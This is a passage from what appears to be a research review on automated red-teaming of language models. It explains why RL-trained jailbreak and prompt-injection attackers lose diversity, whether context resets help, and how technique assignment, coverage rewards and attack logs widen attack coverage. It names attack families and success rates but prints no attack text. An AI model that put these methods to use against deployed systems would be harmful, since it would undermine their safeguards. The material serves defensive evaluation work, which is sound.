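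Attacks on different behaviors became more alike too. The average distance between them fell from 0.232 to 0.136 in the co-trained run and to 0.124 in the frozen run. The low ADR therefore doesn't come from the attacker having a different specialty for each behavior.

The evidence about attack families is weaker than the evidence about openings. Hypothetical framing grew from 5% of the co-trained attacker's test attacks to about 60%, while the frozen attacker alternated between that family and format transformation. If the reward determined the mix, a family that was overrepresented among the successes should have become more common in the next batch. In the three earlier runs, the rank correlations between overrepresentation and later growth were close to zero, at 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. They were higher in the new runs, at 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30.

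In one of the earlier runs, the mix of families became more even, with the Herfindahl index falling from 0.400 to 0.277. But the attacks within each family became more alike, and the average distance between attacks from the same family on the same behavior fell from 0.208 to 0.130. This loss of variety lowers ADR without necessarily reducing coverage.

### How much is due to length?

The attacks averaged 221 characters at the start and grew to 311 in the co-trained run, 418 in the frozen run and 367 in the slow run. Tava adjusted for length much as he had in his first study, which raised the final ADRs to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84.

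On that basis, length accounts for about 30% of the loss in the co-trained run, 10% in the frozen run and just under half in the slow run. These shares are rough, because most pairs of attacks fell into the longest length band. When Tava drew a new set of attacks from the same co-trained attacker, the adjustment raised ADR only from 0.52 to 0.54. The frozen run is the best evidence that length isn't the main cause, since its attacks lengthened the most but length accounted for the smallest share of its loss.

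A comparison of three-word sequences found no narrowing, but this is weak evidence because attacks on the same behavior shared very few of these sequences even before training.

### Is the reward really to blame?

Tava's evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. He trained only one attacker under each condition. He planned the ADR comparison for the first 12 updates and extended the runs after seeing the results, and most of the other analyses were exploratory. A single classifier judged the attacks, nobody checked its decisions by hand, and one embedding model supplied all the distances. He also didn't measure whether an update made a particular successful attack more likely, which is the central step in the explanation.

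The main limitation is that every run used the same reward. Training must have caused the fall in ADR, since the comparison is with the same attacker before training. But we can't tell from these runs how much of the fall comes from rewarding success and how much from random drift or other effects of repeated updates.

*CoFiBreak* comes closer to the missing experiment, because it produced more varied attacks when it rewarded both variety and effectiveness than when it rewarded effectiveness alone. But rewarding variety might help regardless of what caused the narrowing. A more direct test would weaken the reward for success. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a method that does this for reasoning problems. It reduces the reinforcement for correct answers, keeps the full penalty for wrong ones, and prevents part of the collapse. Whether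 the same would hold for attacks is unknown.

Comparisons between existing attackers are mixed. *CoFiBreak* found that SEMA, an attacker trained only for effectiveness, had the highest success rate of the earlier systems and the least variety among those that attack over several messages. SEMA's diversity score was 0.17 on one standard benchmark. TROJail, another trained attacker with no explicit reward for variety, scored 0.34, but its first attempts succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 77% for SEMA. TROJail also needs about ten model calls to produce an attack, while SEMA needs one, so the two differ in much more than diversity.

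In another experiment, rewarding success did little harm to variety. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker at NVIDIA, with a reward that depended only on success and correct formatting. For the kinds of goals used in training, the success rate rose from 34% to 85%. The successful attacks were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model, and among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied.

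Their prompts may explain the difference. Tava let the attacker choose its strategy, whereas each of Padmakumar's 36,220 training prompts named a specific goal and suggested a way to disguise it. GRPO compares attacks written from the same prompt, so it mainly compared attacks with the same suggested disguise. A disguise that worked less often wouldn't have lost out directly to a better one. Some of the measured variety probably came from the subject matter, because the researchers compared attacks with different specific goals. Even so, their result is a good reason not to treat collapse as inevitable when success is rewarded.

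An earlier pilot by the same team produced something that looks more like fixation. When the prompt included an example attack, the attacker sometimes learned to repeat it unless the reward penalized copying. The example was in the context, but the attacker learned to copy it because copying earned reward during training.

### What remains after a reset

Tava's attacker never saw its earlier attacks, so its narrowing can't be fixation, and clearing its context wouldn't reverse it. If a developer took the co-trained attacker after its last update and cleared its context before every attack, about 85% of its attacks on the training behaviors would still begin with the same four words. Going back to the untrained weights would restore the original spread of attacks, but only about 4% of that model's attacks succeeded.

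Other attackers may narrow in both ways. AdvGRPO's multi-turn version sees its own earlier messages and the target's replies while it writes, and its weights have had the same kind of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their controlled diversity comparison only on the single-turn version, so they can't say whether the conversation adds to the narrowing. If it does, clearing the context could restore some variety, but only as much as the trained weights still produce from the original instructions.

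## Does clearing the context restore coverage?

After a context reset, each attack is an independent draw from the attacker's own mix of attack families, so the formula behind Perttula and Liikkanen's sampling objection applies. If a fresh attack falls in family i with probability p_i, the expected number of families in n fresh attacks is

Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Deleting text from the context doesn't change any p_i, which limits what a reset can recover.

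### What fresh attacks can reach

Suppose an attacker uses ten families with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. On average, 50 fresh attacks reach about 7.2 of them, and 500 reach about 9.8. If training raises the first family to 0.90 and shrinks the other nine in proportion, 50 fresh attacks reach about 4.0 families. Each of the other nine is now one-sixth as likely as before, so the trained attacker needs about 300 attacks to reach as many families as it used to reach in 50.

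The rarest families take many fresh attacks to find. If a family has a 0.005 probability of appearing in each attack before training, a developer needs about 600 attacks for a 95% chance of seeing it. After training, the developer needs about 3,600 for the same chance.

These numbers include families where every attack failed, which coverage excludes. Multiplying each p_i by the family's success rate corrects for this. If one attack in five succeeds in every family, 50 fresh attacks from the untrained attacker succeed in about 4.3 families, out of the 7.2 attempted.

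How much coverage a reset adds depends on what the attacker would have done with its context intact. In one simple form of fixation, every attack after the first has an 80% chance of reusing the family of an earlier attack and a 20% chance of being a fresh draw. The 80% is invented for illustration. The table gives the expected number of families.

| | Copying, 50 attacks | Reset every time, 50 attacks | Reset every time, 500 attacks |
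|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| After training | 1.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

In this example, the reset removes all fixation and adds two to three families in both rows. But the trained attacker with a reset before every attack still covers slightly less than the untrained attacker that copies itself four times out of five.

The result reverses if the attacker uses its context to avoid repeating earlier attacks. An attacker that never repeats a family until it has tried them all covers ten families in ten attacks. Ten attacks that each start with a cleared context cover about 4.3 families, so clearing the context would cut that attacker's coverage by more than half.

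We need experiments to tell which of these attackers is closer to a real one. The relevant experiments come from other tasks, including product ideas, short questions, laboratory searches and web research.

### One long session or ten fresh starts

In the fitness-product experiment by Deng and colleagues, ten ideas from one continued GPT-4o session seemed to cover more categories (about 12, from 3 + 9 × 1.023) than the first ideas from ten fresh sessions (8.71).

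They don't report the 12, which is calculated from their averages, and a fitted slope limits the endpoint without determining it exactly. The slope is a weighted average of the nine increases between successive ideas, with the middle increases counting most. Since an idea can add at most three categories, no curve with that slope can end below 9.9. If the curve flattens as it goes, as such curves usually do, it can't end below 11.4. Either way, the continued session covered more categories than ten fresh starts did.

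The same check supports the comparison for the two newer models. If their curves flatten, a continued session ends at 11.2 or higher for GPT-5.6 Sol and at 10.4 or higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In both cases, this is above the total for ten first ideas. The margin is much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so resetting before every idea would have reduced its coverage less.

Restarting did add categories when each session ran to ten ideas. Deng and colleagues pooled ten such sessions and found 18.76 categories for GPT-4o and 16.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 26.34 for ten people. GPT-5.6 Sol went from about 12 categories in one session to about 16 in ten, but that took 90 more ideas. Nobody ran a single session of 100 ideas, which might have produced the extra four categories without any resets.

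In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches more directly, using questions with many acceptable answers. They wrote 100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or the name of a capital city in Africa, and took another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Across ten independent answers to each prompt, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers, Gemini 2.0 Pro 2.25 and Claude 3 Opus 2.04. GPT-4o named the same hybrid SUV in all five fresh requests for the best car of 2023, while eight people named eight different cars.

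They then tried four methods with those three models on the 100 prompts they had written, taking eight answers per prompt:

- sampling each answer independently,
- rewording the prompt each time,
- adding an instruction to give every user a novel answer,
- keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one.

Rewording and the general instruction helped only a little. Asking for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the context helped most and brought all three models roughly level with eight human writers.

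This method changes two things at once, by including the model's earlier answers in the context and asking for different ones. The general instruction had a weak effect, which suggests that asking for novelty does little by itself. Without the earlier answers in its context, the model has no information about what would count as different.

The gain seems to be more than rewording. Zhang and colleagues counted two answers as distinct only if someone who had read one would benefit from the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names was a repeat. A classifier trained on 1,000 human-labeled pairs made these judgments. It agreed with people on 79% of another 100 pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix, so the counts are approximate.

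The three models date from 2024 and early 2025. Deng and colleagues didn't use this test, but their results from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on fitness products are in the same direction.

Larger models also had narrower starting distributions. Ten fresh samples from Gemma 2 contained 5.66 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. For Llama 3.1, the count fell from 5.24 with 8 billion parameters to 3.20 with 405 billion. Some of the small models' variety was of little use. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, had the most distinct answers (6.74) but scored below the 8-billion-parameter model on a measure that also counted quality. If attackers follow the same pattern, clearing the context returns a stronger attacker to a narrower mix of attacks.

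### An agent that explored more without its history

The best evidence for a reset comes from a task in which the model had a score to improve. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five language models choose laboratory experiments from large grids of options, such as which amino acid to put at each of four positions in a protein. The results came from seven datasets of existing measurements. Each campaign lasted ten rounds. The model chose three to ten candidates per round, and the prompt listed every candidate tested so far with its result.

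The models stayed close to that list. Only one automatic search method in the comparison stayed closer to its own history, and it works by changing a single feature of the best candidate so far. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but how much they intended to explore was unrelated to how novel their choices were. It helped somewhat to give them a statistical tool that estimates the uncertainty of each candidate's result.

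Akke and colleagues then removed the list of tested candidates from the prompt. The agent could still call the statistical tool, which learned from all the results and suggested what to test next. Through these suggestions, the agent kept access to much of the information from its earlier tests.

The agent explored more when it could not see the history of earlier tests. Novelty is the share of features in which a new candidate differs from the closest one already tested. With the history in context, the agent's novelty was 0.23 to 0.36 below that of random choice. Removing the history raised novelty by 0.04 to 0.06, roughly a sixth of the gap. The agent's avoidance of uncertain candidates shrank more, by about half when the prompt disguised the chemistry, though that estimate is imprecise.

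The tool originally let the agent include or exclude particular kinds of candidate. Without its history, the agent imposed the same restrictions every round because it had no record of having done so before. These preferences came from its weights and the task description, so they returned after every reset. Akke and colleagues switched the option off for the main test. They also tested the two changes, removing the history and switching off the option, separately on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the history accounted for nearly all of the gain in novelty, and switching off the option had little effect.

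More exploration didn't clearly improve results. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, the ordinary agent scored between 0.66 and 0.86, and removing its history changed that by between −0.06 and +0.02. Keeping the history seemed to hurt more on problems that reward a wide search, but the correlation of 0.6 has a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.96. A developer who wants coverage would care more about exploration than about the best single result, as long as enough of the new attempts succeed.

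Akke and colleagues also left the history in place and added a sentence telling the model to consider every candidate and think about reducing uncertainty. None of the exploration measures changed significantly. In *NoveltyBench*, by contrast, a request for something different worked very well.

A model can tell whether an answer is different by reading the list in its context, but it can't tell from that list which untested candidates are the most uncertain. A model asked for a high score also has reason to stay near whatever has scored well, unlike a model asked only for another riddle. Red-teaming has elements of both tasks, since the attacks have to succeed and the developer also wants variety.

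The history's influence may not depend much on the scores in it. Akke and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gupta and colleagues, in which shuffling the results attached to past experiments made little difference to how well models performed. Gupta's team concluded that the models ignored feedback. Akke and colleagues suggest instead that the same candidates were still in the context and still drew the model towards them. If that is right, hiding the judge's verdicts from an attacker would do little to reduce the influence of old attacks left in its context.

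### When forgetting helps

Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, give a simple account of why discarding history might pay off. If q_j is the probability that attempt j fails given that all the earlier attempts failed, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_K

Discarding history helps when stale or misleading material in it has been raising the later q's, but hurts when the agent would have used the history to lower them.

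The same reasoning applies to finding an attack family. With a reset before every attack, each attack misses family i with probability 1 − p_i, and summing the results over all families gives the coverage formula. If a family has a 10% chance of appearing in each fresh attack, twenty fresh attacks find it 88% of the time. Without resets, seeing earlier attacks from other families could change that chance from the second attack on. If it fell to 2%, twenty attacks would find the family 39% of the time, and resetting would be well worthwhile. If it rose to 20%, they would find it 99% of the time, and resetting would be a mistake.

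Su and colleagues tested several ways of handling history in a web-research agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. One version deleted everything except the most recent exchanges whenever the context reached 64,000 tokens. On 700 text questions, each attempted three times, it answered 73.7% correctly, compared with 69.0% for a version that kept everything.

About 70% of that gain came from one set of 200 questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 71.3%. On another set it fell slightly, from 71.7% to 70.7%. Deleting older search results while keeping the rest scored 72.6% overall, and replacing the old history with a written summary scored 73.1%. Since these milder methods did nearly as well, much of the benefit may come from a shorter context rather than from forgetting a bad line of search. Su and colleagues call their account plausible but don't claim to have shown that it caused the gain.

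The reset did worse than full history on two benchmarks that involve searching for images. Accuracy fell from 27.3% to 24.7% on one and from 23.3% to 21.8% on the other. An agent can't combine evidence it has discarded. This might matter less in red-teaming, where an attack from a new family often doesn't need the details of earlier attacks, but that is a guess.

Forgetting also leads to repeated work. On 100 further questions, Su and colleagues compared an agent that saw only recent exchanges with one that also saw images of its older history. The first made about 100 model calls per question and the second made 79, with almost the same accuracy (62.9% and 64.0%). An attacker that resets after every attack will likewise keep rediscovering the common attack families.

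### Forty-two short records or six full ones

A developer can keep some information about earlier attacks without keeping their full text. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, had an agent attempt the same problem repeatedly, with a score after each attempt. The agent made 100 attempts at each data-science competition and 50 at each problem that involved writing fast code for graphics processors. The context could hold 32,000 tokens, and the history soon exceeded that limit.

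The basic version kept as many recent attempts as would fit and dropped the rest. On average, the model saw 6.2 past attempts in full. Another version reduced every attempt to a short note on the strategy and its outcome, and let the model open any attempt in full. With these notes, the model saw an average of 42.0 attempts and used a third fewer tokens.

In the first tenth of a run, when there was little history to manage, each version set a new best score in about 35% of attempts. After that, the version with short notes set a new best in 12.0% of attempts and the basic version in 10.2%. The version with short notes also had the best final results with all three models on both kinds of problem, averaging 8.6% better than the basic version.

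A third version merged older attempts into one running summary. It used about as few tokens as the version with short notes, but only 9.7% of its later attempts set a new best. Shortening the text was therefore not enough. Keeping the records separate seems to have helped the agent see which approaches it had already tried.

This is only indirect evidence against forgetting. Tam and colleagues measured improvement rather than variety, and every version kept some history, so none of them corresponds to a full reset. Short notes are still attractive for red-teaming, because the attacker can learn from a note that role-play failed three times without seeing three finished role-play attacks to imitate. The experiment didn't test whether models copy less from notes than from full examples.

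How much accumulated history helps also seems to depend on the problem. Tam and colleagues combined the short notes with a pruned library of lessons and compared this system with AIDE, an agent that searches a branching tree of solutions and has access to less information about its past attempts. In the competitions, their system's lead over AIDE shrank from 3.5% at the first attempt to 1.4% after 100. On the code problems, its lead kept growing, and its final code ran 2.99 times as fast as the standard version, compared with 1.85 times for AIDE's.

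Their explanation is that good competition entries differ in kind, so trying several separate ideas works well, while code gets faster through small improvements that build on one another. Searching for new attack families is more like the competitions, and refining an attack within one family is more like the code. A reset would then do less harm in the search for new families than in the refinement. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this to be more than suggestive.

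### Partial resets

Most systems that clear their context carry something over. In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) trained a web-research agent that decides when to clear its context. Before each reset, the agent summarizes what to keep, including useful evidence and failed ideas. The next segment starts with the original question and this summary, whereas a full reset would keep only the question.

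Ma and colleagues compared this with an automatic version that wrote the same kind of summary only when the context was 90% full. On 185 difficult questions, the agent that chose when to reset scored 65.23 and the automatic version scored 54.95. Its median first reset came at turn 67, compared with turn 217 for the automatic version.

Better timing may not explain the whole difference. The agent that timed its own resets searched for an average of 218 turns per question, compared with 112 for the automatic version, and more searching can find more answers. Ma and colleagues had also trained the agent with self-timed resets, so automatic resets were less familiar to it.

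Resets can also go wrong. Under one of the training schemes that Ma and colleagues rejected, the agent began to reset earlier and more often, then repeated the same searches over and over. They blame how the scheme assigned credit for success, but an agent that remembers its past searches poorly is prone to such loops.

A summary can also carry fixation across a reset. The model writes it with the whole old context in view, so whatever dominated the session will probably dominate the summary. If the summary lists the attack families already tried, the attacker can avoid them in the next segment, but if it describes the most successful attack so far, the attacker may copy that attack and stay in the same family, even with an almost empty context.

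The agent in the biochemical study had a different kind of partial reset. It couldn't see any past candidates, but the statistical tool had learned from them and still guided it. The equivalent in red-teaming would be a separate program that tracks which attack families have succeeded and suggests where to look next, while the model that writes the attacks never sees the old ones.

### Attack libraries that outlast a reset

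Clearing the context does not remove an attacker's history if the attacker can still look up its old attacks. Su and colleagues' definition of a reset distinguishes losing the history from moving it to an outside store. An agent that has moved its history may have little more than a file name in its context, yet it has lost nothing. Because the context just after clearing may look the same in both cases, one has to check whether the agent can read the history later.

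Attack libraries such as those of AutoRedTeamer and PIMiner are stores of this kind. A file of saved drafts, like the one GPT-Red's attacker keeps, can have the same effect if the attacker can still read it after a reset.

Suppose the library in the ten-family example holds only attacks from the two most common families, and the untrained attacker follows a retrieved example 80% of the time. Each of the other eight families then appears at one-fifth of its original probability. Fifty attacks reach about 4.4 families instead of 7.2, even though each attack starts from a cleared context. The attacker that copied its own earlier attacks 80% of the time also reached about 4.4 families, so in this example the library cancels the entire gain from clearing the context.

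The agents in Tam and colleagues' study kept a library of lessons from earlier attempts, which remained when the attempts themselves dropped out of the context. How closely a real attacker follows such a library probably depends on the model. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b picked 6.4 to 7.1 lessons per attempt, while GPT-6 Luna picked 1.2 to 1.9 and GPT-6 Sol picked 0.5 to 0.6.

How a developer maintains the library also matters. Tam and colleagues got the best results by deleting any lesson that the model hadn't picked for five attempts in a row, which in one setting cut the library from 312 lessons to 31. This rule makes sense when the aim is one excellent solution. In red-teaming it could reduce coverage, because unused lessons would often come from rare families, and deleting them would make those families rarer still.

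Another version turned lessons that had contributed to an improvement into permanent rules, which appeared in every later prompt. For an attacker, such a rule would become part of the original instructions, so clearing the context would not be enough to remove it; the developer would have to edit the instructions.

Emptying the library is the surest way to get a real reset, but it deletes attacks that the developer may want for checking whether a fix works. The developer can instead keep the library and switch off retrieval for some of the attacks. In the ten-family example, running 25 of the 50 attacks without the library and the other 25 with it raises the expected number of families from 4.4 to 6.3, which recovers about two thirds of the lost coverage.

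## What widens coverage when a reset does not?

A context reset does not change how likely the attacker is to write attacks from each family when given its original instructions. To reach the rare families sooner, a developer has to change the instructions, the training reward, or the record of past attacks that the attacker sees. Which of these to change depends on what caused the narrowing.

### Assigning a technique

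If an attacker favors a few families from its first attack, the developer can vary the instructions. Personas were a way to vary them for product ideas, but for attacks, naming the family in the instructions is more direct.

In AutoPI's sweep, Damianakis and Psounis use each prompt to define one of the 132 entries in their taxonomy, usually with an example, and ask an ordinary model with no extra training for one short attack of that kind. The model then gets three more tries at each entry that failed, with a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. Including one ready-made attack at the start, each scenario gets at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

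When no family is assigned, an attacker can need hundreds of fresh attacks to produce one from a rare family. Among 132 successful attacks from AutoPI's sweep, 73% contained the assigned entry. If an attacker followed its assignments that often, three attempts would give a 98% chance of at least one attack from the assigned family. The real rate may differ because the 73% comes only from successful attacks. An attack from the assigned family may also fail.

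The cleanest comparison is between two versions of AutoPI. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, the version that only wrote variants of the ready-made attack broke 67.0% of the AgentDojo scenarios and covered 20 of the 34 techniques. The sweep broke only 42.9% but covered 31. Assignment covered 11 more techniques but broke over a third fewer scenarios. Together, the two runs broke 70.6% of the scenarios and covered 32 techniques, so a developer who can run both gets wide coverage without breaking fewer scenarios.

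Each attempt takes only about 0.6 GPU-seconds, but the full sweep ran the target 305,400 times and took about 96 GPU-hours. Anyone testing a hosted model would also pay for every run. A shorter sweep without second tries still covered 26 techniques with 230 successes, while no rival attacker covered more than 22, even with up to 788 successes.

The sweep's advantage was less clear in two harder tests. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it broke only six of 97 scenarios, too few to say much about coverage. On the IPI Arena benchmark, the attacker model declined some goals, and 24% of the sweep's attempts produced no usable text. When Damianakis and Psounis compared eight successes from each attacker there, PIMiner's covered an average of 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's covered 8.8. PIMiner puts about five techniques into each attack, while AutoPI uses fewer than two. Testing every pair of entries would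 close some of that gap, but it would take 8,646 attacks per scenario instead of 132.

### Can a taxonomy find what isn't on it?

A sweep can't include a technique that nobody has listed. The model may still produce one by accident, since 27% of the successes lacked the assigned entry. But the labeling sorts every attack into the same taxonomy, so a new technique would probably be labeled as the most similar listed one or go unrecorded. Full coverage therefore means that a target has failed in every listed way, and it may also fail in ways that aren't listed.

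AutoPI's sweep also never succeeded with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeal, although all three were on its list and each worked for at least one rival. Six techniques worked only for AutoPI. A developer therefore has a good reason to run a freely searching attacker alongside a sweep.

Damianakis and Psounis also measured variety by embedding distance, which doesn't depend on the taxonomy. On the scenarios that the ready-made attack couldn't break, AutoPI's successful attacks were farther apart than any rival's with both embedding models they tried. With the main model, the average distance was 0.52 for AutoPI and 0.44 for PIMiner. AutoPI's variety is therefore not just a product of the labels, though this doesn't show that any of its techniques were new.

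The taxonomy is a file, so the next sweep includes any new entry without a change to the program. Someone still has to discover new entries, and the obvious place to look is among attacks that work but don't fit any existing entry well.

### Varying the goals

Earlier, in 2024, Beutel and colleagues varied the goals of the attacks. They had a language model invent goals from a few examples, or extract them from a collection of human red-team conversations. Each goal came with a yes-or-no test of success and an example attack. The attacker, a model about the size of GPT-3.5, received a higher reward if its attack resembled that example, which kept attacks on different goals distinct.

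The table shows their jailbreak results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. Style distance leaves out differences that come from the goals.

| Training reward | Distance | Style distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Success and difference from earlier batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
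| Success on varied goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus difference from its own past attacks | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with difference measured by style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Rewarding success on varied goals, rather than success alone, raised the average distance from 0.02 to 0.11 and lowered the success rate by only seven percentage points. But the attacker mostly ignored the goals, achieving the specific goal in 15% of cases, and in only 3% after training to write several different attacks in a row. Half of its success reward came from a general classifier of unsafe content, which was easier to satisfy than the specific goal.

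In the prompt injection experiments, each goal's own test was the only measure of success, so the attacker could not take that shortcut. The trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42% of cases. An assignment in the prompt may therefore have little effect during training unless the reward depends on following it. The same presumably applies to an assigned technique.

### Why different wording is easy to fake

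A developer can also add a reward for variety to counter the narrowing caused by rewarding success. Many such rewards measure the distance between texts, which an attacker can increase without finding a new technique.

Suppose each attack's vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length, one from the technique and one from irrelevant filler. If two attacks share a technique but have unrelated filler, their cosine similarity is 0.5, so their cosine distance is also 0.5. Without the filler, the distance would be zero. The filler therefore earns the attacker a large reward for variety without increasing coverage.

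Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker could easily increase diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long attacks. They also multiplied the rewards for success, difference and length instead of adding them, so a failed attack got little reward for being different. The attacker trained to differ from earlier batches (third row of the table) scored higher for diversity than the one trained only for success, but its attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

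Their partial solution was to remove the goal from the comparison. If φ(p) is the vector for attack p, and P is a projection onto the space spanned by the example attacks for the current goals, then

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

The reward for a new attack is 1 minus its highest similarity to any earlier attack in the sequence, calculated from these reduced vectors, so changing the topic now adds little to the reward. Style distance rose from 0.38 to 0.48, while the success rate fell from 86% to 79%. But the reward still depends on comparing texts, so a change of tone could raise it without changing the technique.

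Only the attackers trained to differ from their past attacks became more varied over ten attempts, even though the others were also prompted to try something different. By contrast, the newer models in the product-idea and short-question studies used earlier answers to avoid repetition.

### Paying for unexplained successes

*PIPETTE* bases the reward on technique. It uses the same kind of strategy dictionary and Explainability Score (ES) as the comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer. The dictionary has 32 components, chosen so that a few at a time can rebuild the description of each successful attack. They serve as a list of techniques that nobody had to write in advance. The coverage reward is

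r = s × (1 − ES)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A reworded copy of a known attack has an ES near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A success with an ES of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns no coverage reward, however strange it is, so the attacker can't profit from nonsense.

The researchers rebuild the dictionary every 25 training steps because the attacker could otherwise find one technique that wasn't in it and repeat that technique indefinitely. If the dictionary came only from recent attacks, the attacker could return to old techniques once those had dropped out. The researchers therefore keep the old descriptions and add new ones only from attacks with an ES below 0.5, which also stops common techniques from crowding out the rest.

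The coverage reward also helps when every attack in a group succeeds, a case that would provide no training signal in ordinary GRPO. *PIPETTE* calculates a separate advantage for coverage, so training can still favor the less familiar attacks.

The extra reward did not visibly reduce the attacker's success. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker broke 70.5% of the training task pairs at least once, compared with 68.8% for PISmith. On Llama-3.1-8B, it broke 41.1%, compared with 27.3% for PISmith. The researchers then trained copies of each target on the attacks and tested them on the same 40 task pairs. The table counts hijackings under the most successful of three unfamiliar attack methods.

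| Target and type of training | Better of the two rival collections | *PIPETTE*'s collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 2 |

The new collection did better in all four comparisons. In three of them, the resulting model also completed more ordinary tasks than either of the other copies, so its resistance to attacks didn't come simply from refusing tasks. But the counts are small and come from a single set of 40 task pairs.

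The coverage reward may not fully explain *PIPETTE*'s results. Its attacker practiced on 12 task pairs per step, while the two rival attackers practiced on four, and it produced the largest collection. The researchers didn't run their attacker with the coverage reward switched off. They also didn't check the grading model against human labels, so an attacker might learn to write attacks that are merely hard for the grader to explain. The method needs extra model calls to describe and grade each success, but only during training.

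### Giving each style its own competition

Wang and colleagues prevent one attack style from displacing another by rewarding a style only when they request it. They divide 11 styles among four attackers and specify a kind of harm and a style in each prompt. The reward is the product of three numbers: the probability that the response falls under the requested harm, the probability that the attack has the requested style, and a score for how unsafe the response is. A role-play attack therefore gets little reward when the requested style is slang, even if the response is very unsafe.

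They also store the best attacks separately for each combination of harm and style, so a common style can't push a rare one out of the training data. Every 400 steps, they reassign the styles according to what each attacker produces most.

The table shows the share of the 154 combinations that each method filled, for three target models. All the attackers started as GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

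| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on example attacks | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Then trained for success | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Trained with GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned with the combination named | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training for success reduced the share of combinations filled on all three targets, though the total quality score rose. GFlowNets, which aim to produce attacks in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best, did better. But fine-tuning with the combination named in the prompt did at least as well without reinforcement learning, so much of the benefit seems to come from assigning the combination. The full method raised the share filled by another 15 to 21 percentage points.

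The additional attacks weren't much weaker on average. Dividing the total quality score by the number of filled combinations gives 0.69 for the full method and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. When a different model relabeled the styles, the full method's total score fell by 2% to 10% but stayed well ahead. Training took 48 hours, compared with 112 for GFlowNets, because the four attackers could train in parallel. But like AutoPI's sweep, the method searches only for styles on its list.

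Rewards for variety can also make training less reliable. Padmakumar and colleagues tested their general-purpose attacker on goals held out of training. The untrained model succeeded 20.9% of the time. The trained version that did best in validation reached 29.4%, and another, trained against a different target, reached 37.8%. Adding a diversity reward sometimes raised success on these goals and made the successful attacks more varied. In other runs, training broke down and produced a very poor attacker.

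A developer who uses such a reward should therefore plan several training runs and choose between them using goals that weren't in training. Testing partway through each run is also worthwhile, because success on some unfamiliar goals peaked before training ended.

### Keeping a log instead of a transcript

If an attacker imitates the attacks in its context, the developer can replace them with a short record of what the attacker has tried. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a detailed version of this in *PACEvolve*, for finding formulas and writing fast code. They noticed that searches that didn't find a good solution early tended to stay stuck, and they suspect that the record of earlier experiments steered the model towards similar ideas.

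Their system separates broad ideas from individual attempts. A classifier checks whether each of the model's proposals matches an idea already in the pool. The system files matches under the existing idea and adds the rest as new entries. Each idea has a maximum number of attempts, after which the system condenses the results into a few findings. When the pool reaches its maximum size, the model discards the least promising ideas, and a permanent list of rejected ideas stops them from returning.

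The system also resets the context when progress stalls. If the best error so far falls from s_old to s_new, and r is the lowest possible error, the progress made is

R = (s_old − s_new) / (s_old − r)

Yan and colleagues' system tracks R, the share of the remaining gap that a new solution closes. When a running average of R falls below a threshold, the system may return to an earlier point in the search, usually an early one, and drop the recent history from the context. It can also borrow from a parallel search that has made more progress. Yan and colleagues report better results than earlier systems on both kinds of task, but they were looking for the best solution rather than the widest range of ideas.

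In red-teaming, the log would list attack families. It has to record techniques, because a list of rejected wordings only prevents repeated wordings. For example, when AutoPI reworks a failed attack, its prompt lists recent failures to avoid but specifies the same technique.

Limiting the attempts per technique guarantees that the attacker tries every family. With 34 techniques and at most 15 attempts each, the attacker reaches them all within 510 attempts. But if the limit is low, the target can seem to resist a technique that needs persistence. Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash found much more weakness when the attacker concentrated on one family.

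Two features of *PACEvolve* would need changing. It discards the least promising ideas, which could remove rare attack families, just as deleting unused lessons from a library could. It also keeps a permanent list of failures. That list goes out of date when developers retrain the target, because a technique that failed against the old version may work against the new one.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

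Several rows of this table may apply to the same attacker. For instance, a trained attacker that also sees its past attacks may need both a different reward and a shorter record of those attacks.

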